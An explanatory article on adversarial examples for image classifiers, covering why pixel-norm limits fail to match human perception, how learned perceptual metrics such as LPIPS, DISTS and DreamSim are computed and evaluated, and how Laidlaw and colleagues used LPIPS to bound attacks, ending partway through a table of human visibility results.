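# Learned perceptual similarity metrics as adversarial threat models

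## What counts as an adversarial example, and why pixel distances fell short

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label such as "cat" or "stop sign". An adversarial example is a picture deliberately altered so that the classifier returns the wrong label, although a person still sees the original subject. Christian Szegedy's and Battista Biggio's research groups both described such inputs around 2013. Studying them requires a rule for how much alteration is allowed, since replacing a picture of a cat with one of a truck would prove nothing about the classifier. For years that rule was nearly always a limit on the change in pixel values. From about 2019, some researchers responded to the failures of pixel distances by turning to learned perceptual similarity metrics, which compare a neural network's internal activations on the two pictures.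 The best known is LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity).

### The formal setting

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, write the usual definition as three conditions. Let F be the classifier, x an original image with correct label c, x̂ the altered image, D a distance and ε a limit. Then x̂ is an adversarial example if

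F(x) = c, F(x̂) ≠ c, and D(x, x̂) ≤ ε.

The condition on distance is the threat model, which specifies the altered versions of an input that an attacker may use. All the images that satisfy it for a given input form that input's allowed set. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) defines robust accuracy as the share of inputs for which the classifier labels every image in the allowed set correctly.

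Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. An attack is white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the classifier and its training data, and black-box if the attacker has none. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) uses the white-box setting, following Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a defence should hold even if the enemy knows how it works. Most research on perceptual limits also uses this setting.

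For D, the field settled on Lp norms. Write δᵢ for the change in the i-th pixel value. The Lp norm of the whole change is

(Σ |δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p).

Take a grey image of four pixels and change them by 3, −4, 0 and 0 brightness levels. The L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, √(9 + 16) = 5. The L-infinity norm is the largest single change, so 4. (Some attacks use L0, the number of pixels that differ, which is 2 here.)

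The L2 and L-infinity norms can rank the same changes in opposite orders. A common L-infinity limit is 8/255, meaning that no colour value may change by more than 8 levels out of 255. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of tiny photographs, have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. If colour values are scaled from 0 to 1, changing every value by 8 levels gives an L2 norm of about 1.74. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives a smaller L2 norm of 1, but its L-infinity norm is also 1, the largest possible.

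### How attacks, training and testing work

The standard way to search an allowed set is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Aleksander Madry and colleagues made central to the field in 2017. It alternates between two steps. First, it moves the image in the direction that most raises the classifier's loss, which grows as the classifier loses confidence in the correct label. Under an L-infinity limit, it pushes each pixel up or down by the same small amount, according to the sign of the gradient. Under an L2 limit, the step follows the gradient itself. Then, if the image has left the allowed set, PGD projects it back to the nearest allowed point. For L-infinity, it clips every change to the range from −ε to +ε, and for L2, it shrinks the whole change to length ε. Both projections take very little computation, which largely explains why pixel norms became so popular.

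Adversarial training turns the attack into a defence. At each training step PGD alters the current batch of images, and the classifier then learns to label the altered versions correctly. In symbols, training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average, over the training images, of

max loss(F_θ(x̂), c), taken over all x̂ in the allowed set,

with PGD standing in for the maximum, which nobody can compute exactly. The classifier therefore gets practice only on images inside the allowed set that its designer chose.

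A weak attack can miss adversarial examples and make a fragile classifier look robust. Plain PGD also needs hand-picked settings such as the step size. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein addressed these problems in 2020 with Auto-PGD and AutoAttack. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (Duhme, Eilers and Jiang, 2026) describes Auto-PGD as a version of PGD without hand-picked settings. AutoAttack runs two forms of Auto-PGD with different losses, then an attack that looks for the smallest change that crosses the classifier's decision boundary, then a black-box attack that tries random squares of colour. An input counts as correct only if the classifier withstands all four. The public leaderboard RobustBench uses AutoAttack to rank defences under Lp limits, and progress there has levelled off well short of perfect scores, according to Muthukumar and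 colleagues.

### Seeing the change, and changing the label

A "small change" to a picture can mean that people cannot see the change, or that they would still give the picture the same label. A bright sticker on a stop sign is small only in the second sense, since everyone can see the sticker but still recognizes the stop sign.

The perceptual threat model in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) covers only changes that a person cannot perceive. The paper contrasts it with the unrestricted threat model, which covers any image that people put in one class and the classifier puts in another. Muthukumar and colleagues require only that the true label stay the same. Which condition matters depends on whether a person will see the image. If no one will, it hardly matters whether the change is visible. Sharif and colleagues give the example of a disguised traveller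 at an airport, where a guard who notices the disguise can step in regardless of the face-recognition system's result.

For the invisibility condition, every computable distance is meant to approximate what Laidlaw and colleagues call the true perceptual distance, d*(x, x̂), which is how different two images look to people. Two images are indistinguishable as long as d* stays below a threshold ε*, which may vary from one original to another. Researchers can sample d* by asking people, but no formula gives it, and PGD needs a formula. Still, d* seems to refer to something stable. In an experiment in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), twenty volunteers picked the altered images closest to a source image. Their choices agreed well with one another, and their ranking differed from the ranking by L1 norm (the sum of all pixel changes).

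### Large norms that nobody notices

A pixel norm can overestimate how different two images look, giving a large distance where people see no difference. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel makes no visible difference, but every pixel takes its neighbour's value, and wherever the picture has an edge the change is as large as the contrast across that edge. For a pattern of black and white stripes one pixel wide, the shift turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black, which is the largest possible change under any pixel norm.

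Much the same is true of real images. Sharif and colleagues measured two CIFAR-10 pictures after slight shifts and rotations that fooled a classifier. In each image, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed, the L2 distance from the original was at least 15.83 out of a possible 55.43, and some value had changed by at least 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. No commonly used Lp limit would allow these images, so a defence tuned to such a limit is not exposed to them.

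### Modest norms that people do notice

The opposite error is underestimation, where the distance is small but people see a large difference. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter set out to show that this happens in three online studies, one each for L0, L2 and L-infinity, with 399 participants in total. Each participant chose one of ten labels for each of 25 images. One group saw unaltered images, another saw adversarial examples meant to fool only the classifier, and a third saw images at a comparable distance from the originals that the researchers had designed to mislead people too. For L0, a member of the team manually edited handwritten digits from MNIST. For L2 and L-infinity, the researchers guided the attack with SSIM, an older index of structural similarity between images, raising it to make the changes less noticeable and lowering it to make them more noticeable.

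| Norm and size of change | Unaltered | Meant to fool the classifier only | Meant to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, digits, 4–5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, CIFAR-10, distance 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity, CIFAR-10, limit 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The percentages are participants' average accuracy. So at about the same distance, one change can leave the label intact while another destroys it. But the limits were large. An L-infinity limit of 0.1 is about three times the common 8/255, and at that limit even the changes meant to be inconspicuous lowered people's accuracy by twelve points. The team chose the L2 distance of 6 because they found no accepted upper bound in earlier work, and they acknowledge that lower limits might make it impossible to fool people. Their experiment also tested only labels, so a participant who noticed heavy noise but still recognised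 a frog counted as undisturbed.

Ayon Sen, Xiaojin Zhu and their co-authors directly tested when people notice a change to an image. They reported the experiment in a 2019 preprint, *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, and in a 2020 conference paper, *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception*. They changed three photographs (a panda, a macaw and a cat) in ten directions each. Participants used the arrow keys to strengthen a change step by step and stopped when the picture first looked different from the original, the point that psychologists call the just noticeable difference. Of 68 participants, 42 passed the attention checks.

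If a distance matches perception, it should have the same value at that point whatever the direction of change. Sen and colleagues therefore divided the largest value by the smallest, so a perfect measure would score 1. For the median participant, L2 scored between 90 and 143 depending on the photograph, and L-infinity scored about 14. The L3 norm, which the preprint had found to be the closest fit, scored between 11 and 18, hardly better than L-infinity. SSIM did far worse, with ratios above 11,000. Distances in the last hidden layer of Inception V3, a classification network, scored in the hundreds, which suggests that not every network's features match perception. However, two of the ten directions came from attacks designed to disturb that network's output, which may have raised its score.

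The ratios are sensitive to extremes. Two directions altered a single colour value, and about half of the responses for them were "give up", meaning the participant noticed no change even at full strength. But one comparison in the preprint doesn't depend on such extreme cases. Sen and colleagues changed 288 red values in the cat photograph, either scattered at random or gathered around the eyes. The median participant noticed the scattered change at a strength of 62 and the change around the eyes at 37. No choice of p can reproduce this difference, because every Lp norm is the same for two changes that alter the same number of values by the same amount.

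The common L-infinity limit of 8/255 allows some visible changes and excludes some invisible ones. On the panda, participants noticed a standard gradient attack once its norm reached 4/255, half the limit. On the cat, they didn't notice a change to a small central rectangle until its norm reached 35/255, though Inception V3 already misclassified the cat as a lynx at 20/255. Three photographs are a small sample, but one counterexample of each kind is enough to show that the allowed changes are not the same as the invisible ones.

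Changing the pixel-distance limit does not help. Muthukumar and colleagues start from a photograph of a rose hip and apply noise, motion blur and a colour shift, each with an L-infinity norm of 240/255. The fruit stays recognisable in all three. A fourth change with the same norm turns the photograph into a picture of something else. Any limit that allows the blur also allows this fourth change, so a classifier with perfect robust accuracy under that limit would have to mislabel the new picture. Some evidence suggests that training pushes classifiers towards this kind of error. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) tested classifiers on MNIST digits that had been changed, within a norm limit, so that people labelled them differently. Classifiers that were more resistant to ordinary adversarial examples agreed with people less often on these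 digits.

### Attacks outside the norm ball

Overestimation leaves room for attacks that no norm limit covers, and several groups built them. StAdv, from Xiao and colleagues, warps the image instead of altering its colours directly. It chooses a small displacement for each pixel of the new image, and the pixel takes its colour from the displaced spot in the original. That spot usually lies between pixels, so the colour is a weighted average of the four nearest. The attack minimises the sum of a misclassification loss and a penalty on differences between the displacements of neighbouring pixels. The penalty keeps the warp smooth and is zero for a uniform shift of the whole image.

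In the accompanying study, 93 people saw an original and its warped version side by side for two seconds and picked the more realistic one. They chose the warped version 47% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two looked equally realistic. This is good evidence that the warps look natural, but weaker evidence that nobody can see a difference, since the question was about realism.

*Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) introduced ReColorAdv, which applies one function to the colour of every pixel, so that all pixels of one shade change to the same new shade. The attack stores the function's values on a three-dimensional grid of colours and interpolates between them. It limits how far any colour may move and, to keep the function smooth, penalises differences between the shifts of neighbouring colours on the grid. It works best in CIELUV, a colour space where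 equal distances roughly match equal perceived differences. Because uniform changes are harder to notice, the attack can use larger ones. When run on ordinary red, green and blue values, it may move each by about 25 levels, three times the usual 8. If the grid is too fine along the brightness axis, however, the attack might turn the light parts of a white car green and the dark parts purple.

JPEG attacks, which Daniel Kang and colleagues used in 2019, work on the compressed form of the image. JPEG compression divides an image into small blocks and describes each as a sum of wave patterns of different frequencies. The attack changes the weights of those patterns, within a limit, and decodes the result back to pixels, so each changed weight adds a faint ripple across a whole block.

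Training against one of these attacks does little against most of the others, because it exposes the classifier only to the kinds of change that attack makes. A warp that moves an edge by one pixel can change values along that edge by a hundred levels, far more than a classifier trained on changes of up to 8 has seen. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) notes that even small rotations and translations still defeat classifiers hardened under L-infinity limits. When Laidlaw and Feizi trained a CIFAR-10 classifier against StAdv, it got 26% of images right under StAdv, 8% under ReColorAdv and 0.5% under L-infinity changes. L-infinity training carried over better to recolouring (51%) than to warps (16%). They suggest this is likely because recolouring and L-infinity attacks both act on each pixel in place, while StAdv moves features across pixels.

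Training on several attacks at once still leaves gaps, because an attacker can apply one after another. Suppose one rule lets each pixel change by 0.03 and another lets the whole image darken by up to 10%. If two pixels have brightness 0.5 and 0.8, darkening both by 10% and adding 0.03 to the first gives 0.48 and 0.72. This breaks the pixel rule, because the second pixel has changed by 0.08, and the darkening rule, because the two have darkened in different proportions. Laidlaw and Feizi prove that such images exist for any original that is not too dark. Their classifier trained on the combination of StAdv, ReColorAdv and L-infinity changes got 3.6% right under that combination, though the network was small and a larger one might have done better. Laidlaw and Feizi also measured LPIPS while combining recolouring with L-infinity changes. The combined attack was much stronger, although the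 learned distance from the original rose little and sometimes fell.

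## How a learned perceptual distance is computed

By 2018, researchers training networks to generate or sharpen pictures often compared the output with its target using the internal activations of VGG, a network built to classify photographs, because comparing raw pixels gave poor results. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) tested how well such comparisons match human judgment and introduced LPIPS, the metric that most perceptual threat models use.

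### From activations to a distance

A convolutional network processes an image in layers. Each layer slides a set of small filters over the output of the layer before it, and each filter produces a map of how strongly its pattern appears at every position. These maps are called channels, and the numbers in them are the layer's activations. A layer with 64 filters describes each position with 64 numbers, one per channel. Early layers have many positions and respond mostly to edges and colours, while later layers have fewer positions and respond to larger structures.

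To compute LPIPS, a program runs both images through the same network and collects the activations of several layers (five in AlexNet, a small classifier that Zhang and colleagues often use). At each position it divides the channel vector by its own length, so that every vector has length one. It then divides everything in a layer by √(wh), where w and h are the width and height of that layer's maps. Joining all the resulting numbers end to end gives one long vector for each image, φ(x), and the distance is the Euclidean distance between the two vectors:

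d(x, x̂) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x̂)‖₂.

Laidlaw and colleagues use this form to define their threat model. If uₗ(x) stands for the length-one vectors of layer l, the same formula reads

d(x, x̂) = √( Σₗ (1/(wₗhₗ)) Σ ‖uₗ(x) − uₗ(x̂)‖² ),

where the inner sum runs over the positions in the layer. Dividing by wₗhₗ makes that sum an average, so a layer with 3,000 positions counts no more than a layer with 100.

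For example, a layer might have two channels and a 2 × 2 map of positions. At one position, the original image gives activations (3, 4) and the altered image gives (4, 3). Both vectors have length 5, so scaling them to unit length gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which are √(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.283 apart. If the two images agree at the other three positions, dividing by √4 gives a distance of 0.141 for the layer. If another layer had a distance of 0.1, the total would be √(0.141² + 0.1²) = 0.173.

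Now suppose the altered image gives (6, 8) instead. This also becomes (0.6, 0.8), so the distance is zero. At any position, only the proportions between channels directly affect the distance, though a stronger activation can still change the proportions in a later layer. The scaling also limits the distance. These networks normally replace negative activations with zero, so two length-one vectors can be at most √2 apart, and a distance over five layers cannot exceed √10, or about 3.16.

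### Two versions of the same number

The original definition by Zhang and colleagues differs in two ways. It gives every channel a learned weight, and it has no square root:

d(x, x̂) = Σₗ (1/(wₗhₗ)) Σ ‖aₗ ⊙ (uₗ(x) − uₗ(x̂))‖²,

where aₗ holds the weights for layer l and ⊙ multiplies channel by channel. Laidlaw and colleagues drop the weights, which spares them from collecting human judgments to fit new ones for each network, and take the square root.

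Both papers call the result LPIPS, so it's easy to misread a limit. In the example above, the version with the square root gives 0.141, while the original version with all weights set to one gives 0.283² / 4 = 0.02. A limit of 0.5 in the threat-model version therefore corresponds to 0.25 in the unweighted original. With learned weights there is no fixed conversion, because the ratio depends on which channels changed. Swapping AlexNet for VGG also changes the numbers, so a limit can be interpreted only if the paper states both the formula and the network.

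The square root also affects what one can prove. Euclidean distance obeys the triangle inequality, so if A is within 0.1 of B and B is within 0.1 of C, then A is within 0.2 of C. Squared distance doesn't obey it, since three points at 0, 1 and 2 on a line have squared distances of 1 between neighbours but 4 between the ends.

### Asking people which patch is closer

To fit the weights and test the metric, Zhang and colleagues collected about 484,000 human judgments in a dataset called BAPPS (Berkeley-Adobe Perceptual Patch Similarity). Its images are 64 × 64 pixel patches, partly because small patches keep attention on colour, texture and sharpness rather than the picture's subject. The team altered the patches with 20 ordinary distortions, such as blur, noise, shifts and JPEG compression, and with 308 combinations of these. They also passed patches through 96 small networks that left typical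 neural-network artefacts. Further test patches came from real programs for enlarging images, deblurring video, colouring black-and-white pictures and generating in-between video frames.

Each trial was a two-alternative forced choice (2AFC). An online worker saw an original patch and two altered versions and picked the version closer to the original, which took about three seconds. Each training example received two votes, and each test example received five.

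Fitting the weights takes four steps:

1. Compute the distance from the original to each altered patch.
2. Feed the two distances to a small auxiliary network that predicts the share of votes for each patch.
3. Adjust the channel weights and the auxiliary network to bring the prediction closer to the real votes, leaving the image network itself unchanged.
4. Reset any negative weight to zero, since a larger difference in a feature should never bring two images closer.

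For AlexNet, this means fitting 1,152 weights. About half ended at zero, including 80% of those in the first layer but only 28% of those in the last.

On the test patches, a metric's score is the share of people who agree with it. If four of five people chose patch A, a metric that puts A closer scores 80% and one that puts B closer scores 20%. A tie scores 50% (*Learning a distance measure from the information-estimation geometry of data*, 2025), which is also the average for random guessing.

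One of the rivals in this test was SSIM, the structural similarity index from 2004. It slides a small window over both images and computes two ratios in each position:

(2μₓμᵧ + c₁) / (μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁) and (2σₓᵧ + c₂) / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂).

μ is the mean pixel value in the window, σ² is the variance, σₓᵧ is the covariance between the two images, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The first ratio falls when the brightness differs, and the second falls when light and dark pixels no longer line up. SSIM multiplies the two ratios and averages the product over all windows, so identical images score 1.

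| Metric | Ordinary distortions | Network artefacts | Real programs | Average of all six test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 59.9% | 77.8% | 60.3% | 63.2% |
| SSIM | 60.3% | 79.1% | 59.8% | 63.1% |
| Untrained network | 60.5% | 80.7% | 61.1% | 64.3% |
| AlexNet, all weights equal | 70.6% | 83.1% | 65.0% | 68.9% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet, learned weights) | 73.9% | 83.4% | 65.3% | 69.8% |
| People | 80.8% | 84.4% | 69.5% | 73.9% |

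Most of the gain over L2 comes from the trained network's features, and the learned weights add less than one point on average. That supports Laidlaw and colleagues' decision to leave the weights out. Training matters, since an untrained network does little better than L2, but it does not require labels. BiGAN, which learned to generate images without labels, reached 68.4%. SSIM did poorly partly because BAPPS includes shifts and warps, and Zhang and colleagues point out that its designers did not intend it for those distortions.

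The average figure for people, 73.9%, is a little high because it counts each voter as agreeing with themselves. It comes from the formula p² + (1 − p)², where p is the share of votes for one patch. A four-to-one vote gives 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, but two different people drawn from those five agree only 60% of the time. The same correction lowers the average to about 67%. By that measure, LPIPS predicts one person's vote at least as well as another person's vote does. This is possible because people disagree a lot on these patches, and a metric that follows the majority will beat a typical individual.

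Zhang and colleagues also tried retraining the whole network on the human votes. On distortions of the kinds it had trained on, the retrained VGG scored 81.4%, close to the 82.6% for people. On the output of real programs, however, the retrained AlexNet scored 64.3%, slightly below the 65.0% it had reached with no fitting at all. So a closer fit to the judged distortions did not carry over to other distortions. This matters for adversarial use, because BAPPS contains no changes designed to fool a network. (Laidlaw and colleagues later ran a human study on adversarial images.)

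### Asking people whether anything changed

A forced choice shows which of two changes is larger, but not whether either is visible. To test visibility, Zhang and colleagues ran a just-noticeable-difference (JND) test. People saw two patches for one second each, with a quarter-second gap between them, and said whether the patches were the same. Each of 9,600 pairs received three answers. People called 27.9% of the distorted pairs "same".

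The researchers scored each metric by sorting the pairs from smallest to largest distance and checking how consistently the pairs people had confused came first. Metrics that did well in the forced-choice test also did well here, with a correlation of 0.928 between the two scores.

That is reassuring, but both tests measure only whether a metric puts images in the right order. A metric could order pairs fairly well and still have no single distance at which changes become visible. Sen and colleagues found that pixel norms lack such a threshold.

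### DISTS: tolerance for texture

LPIPS compares two images position by position, so it gives too large a distance when a texture stays the same but its details move. *Image Quality Assessment: Unifying Structure and Texture Similarity*, by Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020), gives the example of a photograph of grass. People find another crop of the same lawn closer to the original than a heavily compressed copy, but LPIPS and SSIM both rate the compressed copy as closer.

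Their metric, DISTS (Deep Image Structure and Texture Similarity), takes its features from a modified VGG and treats the raw pixels as an extra layer, which makes 1,475 maps in all. It then applies the two SSIM ratios to each map as a whole instead of to small windows. The ratio of means, l, measures texture, and the ratio with the covariance, s, measures structure. The distance is

D(x, x̂) = 1 − Σ (α l + β s),

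where the sum runs over all maps, and the positive weights α and β add up to 1.

Suppose a map has values 0, 1, 0, 1 in the original image and 1, 0, 1, 0 in the altered one. Both means are 0.5, so l is 1, a perfect match. The variances are 0.25 and the covariance is −0.25, so s is −1, the worst possible value. The distance between the images depends on the relative weights of texture and structure.

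Ding and colleagues fitted the DISTS weights both to match human quality ratings from KADID-10k, a set of 81 pictures with 25 types of distortion at five strengths, and to give a small distance to any two patches cut from the same texture. When ten people ranked altered textures by similarity to an original, the rank correlation with DISTS was 0.91, against 0.39 for LPIPS and 0.31 for SSIM. DISTS scored 68.9% on BAPPS without training on it, almost the same as the 69.2% for the VGG version of LPIPS.

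DISTS also includes the raw pixels because VGG discards information at every layer, so two different images can have nearly the same features. Ding and colleagues started from an image of pure noise and repeatedly adjusted its pixels to reduce its distance from a photograph. LPIPS recovered most of the photograph but left some visible artefacts, while DISTS recovered the photograph. The square root of the DISTS distance is also a metric in the strict mathematical sense, with zero distance only between identical images.

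Because DISTS tolerates differences in texture, it seems better suited to a threat model that requires the label to stay the same than to one that requires the change to be invisible. Two crops of the same lawn look equally like grass, but a viewer who sees them side by side can easily tell them apart.

### DreamSim: similarity of whole scenes

DreamSim (Fu, Tamir and colleagues, 2023) measures a broader kind of similarity than LPIPS, including pose, layout and the number of objects. It combines three large vision networks. CLIP and its open-source counterpart OpenCLIP were trained to match images with captions, and DINO was trained on images without labels. Each network represents the whole image as one vector, so DreamSim, unlike LPIPS, has no separate features for each position. DreamSim joins the three vectors for each image, and the distance between two images is one minus the cosine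 of the angle between their joined vectors.

To collect human judgments, the team made 100,000 image triplets with Stable Diffusion, a program that generates pictures from text. The three images in a triplet came from the same short prompt, such as "An image of a" followed by a category name. Online workers then chose which of two images was more like the third, the reference, in up to ten rounds of voting. The team dropped a triplet as soon as anyone disagreed and kept the 20,019 with at least six unanimous votes. These triplets make up the NIGHTS (Novel Image Generations with Human-Tested Similarity) dataset.

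Fu and colleagues then adjusted the networks to fit these votes with LoRA, a method that trains a small correction to a network's weights, in this case about 0.67% of the parameters. The training penalised any triplet in which the image people chose was not at least 0.05 closer than the other. The adjustment raised agreement with the votes from 90.8% to 96.2%.

These scores are not comparable to the 70% that LPIPS achieves on BAPPS, even though they are much higher. NIGHTS contains only triplets on which everyone agreed, so a perfect metric would score 100%, whereas split votes make 100% impossible on BAPPS.

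The images in NIGHTS also differ much more than an original and its adversarial version usually do. Fu and colleagues ran a same-or-different test in which images from two pairs alternated, each shown for half a second, and people still called 20.4% of the altered images identical to their originals. Stable Diffusion had generated these images separately, so that figure probably reflects the brief viewing as much as the images. DreamSim's choices also changed least when the researchers mirrored the reference image, and they depended more on the foreground than on the background. That makes sense for finding related pictures, but an attacker working under a DreamSim limit might be able to change the background more than the foreground.

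### Which metrics agree best with people now

*Multidimensional Observer Model and Perceptual Dimensions of Human Image Quality Assessment* (Zhao, Lin and Zhu, 2026) has the most useful recent comparison. It tests a dozen existing metrics and its own model on BAPPS, NIGHTS and PieAPP. PieAPP is a dataset of distorted images with up to 40 votes per comparison, and also the name of a metric trained on it. PSNR, in the last row, is a rescaled L2 error.

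| Metric | BAPPS | PieAPP | NIGHTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the majority's pick | 79.7% | 76.6% | 100% |
| Zhao and colleagues' model | 68.8% | 71.0% | 85.9% |
| DreamSim | 68.3% | 71.9% | 95.7% |
| DISTS | 67.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| LPIPS | 66.2% | 64.0% | 74.5% |
| SSIM | 64.1% | 58.4% | 62.1% |
| PSNR | 63.3% | 58.4% | 56.9% |

DreamSim did best overall, ranking first on two datasets and second on the third. Its large lead on NIGHTS is partly because it was trained on other triplets from that dataset. Zhao and colleagues fitted their own model to each dataset separately. On BAPPS, the top three are within one point. Newer metrics did not do better, and MILO, from 2025, scored 63.4% on BAPPS and tied with SSIM on NIGHTS.

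LPIPS scores lower here than the 69.8% reported in 2018. Averaging over all triplets instead of the six test sets explains only a small part of the difference, so Zhao and colleagues probably ran a different version of LPIPS. Rankings within one study are therefore safer to use than comparisons of scores across studies.

The results on BAPPS and PieAPP matter more for setting limits on an attacker than those on NIGHTS, because they concern distortions of a single image. On these two datasets, even the best metrics are only about five to thirteen points ahead of PSNR, a real but modest improvement for a measure that is supposed to stand in for human sight. All three datasets test choices between two images, not whether people can see a change.

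It is also unclear whether better vision networks will produce better metrics. Zhang and colleagues found in 2018 that features which did well at recognising objects also tended to match human similarity judgments. But Manoj Kumar and colleagues reported in 2022 that this relationship can reverse. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) cites their finding in questioning whether metrics need deep features at all. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) trained networks of the same design on different mixtures of two goals, predicting labels and modelling which images are likely. A mixture did better than either goal alone on BAPPS and on their other tests of human likeness. *A new Image Similarity Metric* (2026) proposes EDOKS, a metric without a neural network, which came close to the deep metrics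 on BAPPS in its designers' own tests.

A single best metric may not exist, because people judge similarity differently depending on the task. Zhao and colleagues' model places images in an abstract space, and they counted the dimensions it needed to come close to its best score. With most of the feature sets they tried, three to eight were enough for BAPPS and PieAPP, while NIGHTS needed up to 96. A model fitted to BAPPS worked almost as well on PieAPP but much worse on NIGHTS. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) presents a metric that lets the user name the aspect to compare. In one of its examples, a video of a cup, the camera angle and sunlight dominate the overall similarity between frames, but a text prompt can make the metric track the handle's position instead.

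## Using the distance to set the attacker's limits

Researchers first used learned distances to measure adversarial images after an attack had made them. They later used these distances to limit the attack itself, which requires a more reliable metric because the attacker can then search for images that the metric scores too low.

### From measuring changes to limiting them

Jordan, Manoj and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples*, wanted to combine several kinds of attack without making the altered images look worse. They treated a threat model as a function that takes a set of images and returns every altered version an attacker may make of them. Threat models can therefore be chained, with the output of one used as the input of the next. Theirs allowed colour changes of up to 8 levels, rotations of up to 7.5 degrees, shifts of up to 3.2 pixels,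 and StAdv-style warps of up to 1.6 pixels.

A chain, like the combined attacks that Laidlaw and Feizi studied, can reach images that no single rule allows. For example, in a picture of a black square on a plain grey background, colour changes of up to 8 levels can lighten the background slightly but cannot move the square's border, where grey and black differ by a hundred levels or more. A warp can move the border but leaves the background unchanged, because neighbouring pixels there all have the same colour. Only the combination can both move the border and lighten the background. Jordan and colleagues prove a general version of this for images with both high-contrast and low-contrast areas.

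They reasoned that people who overlook each small change on its own would probably overlook the combination too, and they used LPIPS and SSIM to check. By those measures, the combined attacks distorted images no more than the individual attacks did, yet they fooled classifiers far more often. The limits were still set in colour levels, degrees and pixels, so they covered only the kinds of change someone had already thought of.

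Jordan and colleagues also left the choice of metric open, requiring only that it be symmetric, give a distance of zero between an image and itself, and be quick to compute. A function that returned zero for every pair of images would meet all three conditions, so the approach depends on evidence that the chosen metric matches what people see.

Laidlaw and colleagues made the distance itself the limit. Their neural perceptual threat model (NPTM) allows every image within a set LPIPS distance of the original, however the attacker produced it. In the notation used earlier, x̂ is an adversarial example under the NPTM if

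F(x̂) ≠ c and d(x, x̂) ≤ ε,

where d is the unweighted LPIPS distance with the square root. The definition replaces the true perceptual distance d* with the computable d. It also replaces the threshold ε*, which may differ from one picture to another, with a single number. Noise that stands out against a clear sky can disappear in gravel, and the NPTM can account for this only if d comes out smaller for the gravel.

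The main attraction of a perceptual distance is that it measures very different changes on a common scale. Laidlaw and colleagues generated images with L-infinity, L2, JPEG, warping (StAdv) and recolouring (ReColorAdv) attacks and measured how far each image was from its original. The Lp distances varied enormously between attacks, while the LPIPS distances were much closer together. An Lp limit wide enough to include the warps would also admit very heavy noise, but a moderate LPIPS limit can cover all five attacks.

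### Which network measures the distance

An attack under the NPTM involves a classifier to fool and a network whose activations define the distance. Laidlaw and colleagues call the attack self-bounded if the classifier's own activations define the distance, and externally bounded if a different network's activations do.

A self-bounded attack needs no second network, but the same limit allows different images for each classifier. Suppose an altered image is 0.4 from the original by classifier A's features and 0.6 by classifier B's. Under a limit of 0.5, the attacker may use this image against A but not against B. B could then appear more robust only because the attacker was not allowed to use the image against it. During self-bounded training, the set of allowed images also changes as the classifier's weights change.

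There is also no fixed conversion between distances from different networks. On ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth category of ImageNet's photographs, AlexNet distances were about twice those from ResNet-50, a deeper classifier. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore paired an AlexNet limit of 0.5 with a self-bounded limit of 0.25. On CIFAR-10, however, their test attacks had an average distance of 1.13 by AlexNet and 0.88 by a ResNet-50 trained against perceptual attacks, a ratio of only 1.3. AlexNet distances compare five layers and ResNet-50 distances four, but this explains little of the gap, since the extra layer would make AlexNet distances only about 12% larger if every layer contributed equally.

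For their main evaluations, Laidlaw and colleagues used externally bounded attacks, with AlexNet measuring the distance. A fixed network gives every classifier the same set of allowed images, and AlexNet's distances best matched human judgments among the networks they tried. AlexNet dates from 2012 and is a weak classifier by later standards, but a network used to measure distance only has to match human perception.

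If the distance is always computed with AlexNet, an attacker can look for changes that hardly affect AlexNet's activations but do affect the classifier's. This is harder in a self-bounded attack, because the limit restricts the classifier's own activations, and any change to its answer has to pass through them.

### Testing the limit on human viewers

To measure how visible the changes to an image are at a given limit, Laidlaw and colleagues ran a study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They tested seven attacks at three limits each. Five were the attacks listed above. The other two, Perceptual Projected Gradient Descent (PPGD) and the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA), search for adversarial examples within an AlexNet LPIPS limit. Each attack targeted a classifier already trained against that attack.

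The researchers used Zhang and colleagues' visibility test, in which people see two images for a second each and say whether they are the same. An attack's perceptibility is the share of its image pairs that participants called different. The researchers also included pairs of identical images, and participants called 4.1% of those different, so even an invisible change would score about 4%.

The paper reports about 14,000 annotations of 2,800 pairs, or five per pair. It also mentions about 1,000 annotations for each attack at each limit, which would total 21,000, the figure in the conference slides by Laidlaw and colleagues. The conclusions below hold with either total.

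| Attack | Small limit | Medium limit | Large limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity (levels out of 255) | 2: 7% | 4: 11% | 8: 39% |
| L2 (pixel values from 0 to 255) | 600: 8% | 1,200: 12% | 2,400: 51% |
| JPEG | 0.0625: 6% | 0.125: 16% | 0.25: 51% |
| StAdv (warping) | 0.025: 8% | 0.05: 17% | 0.1: 37% |
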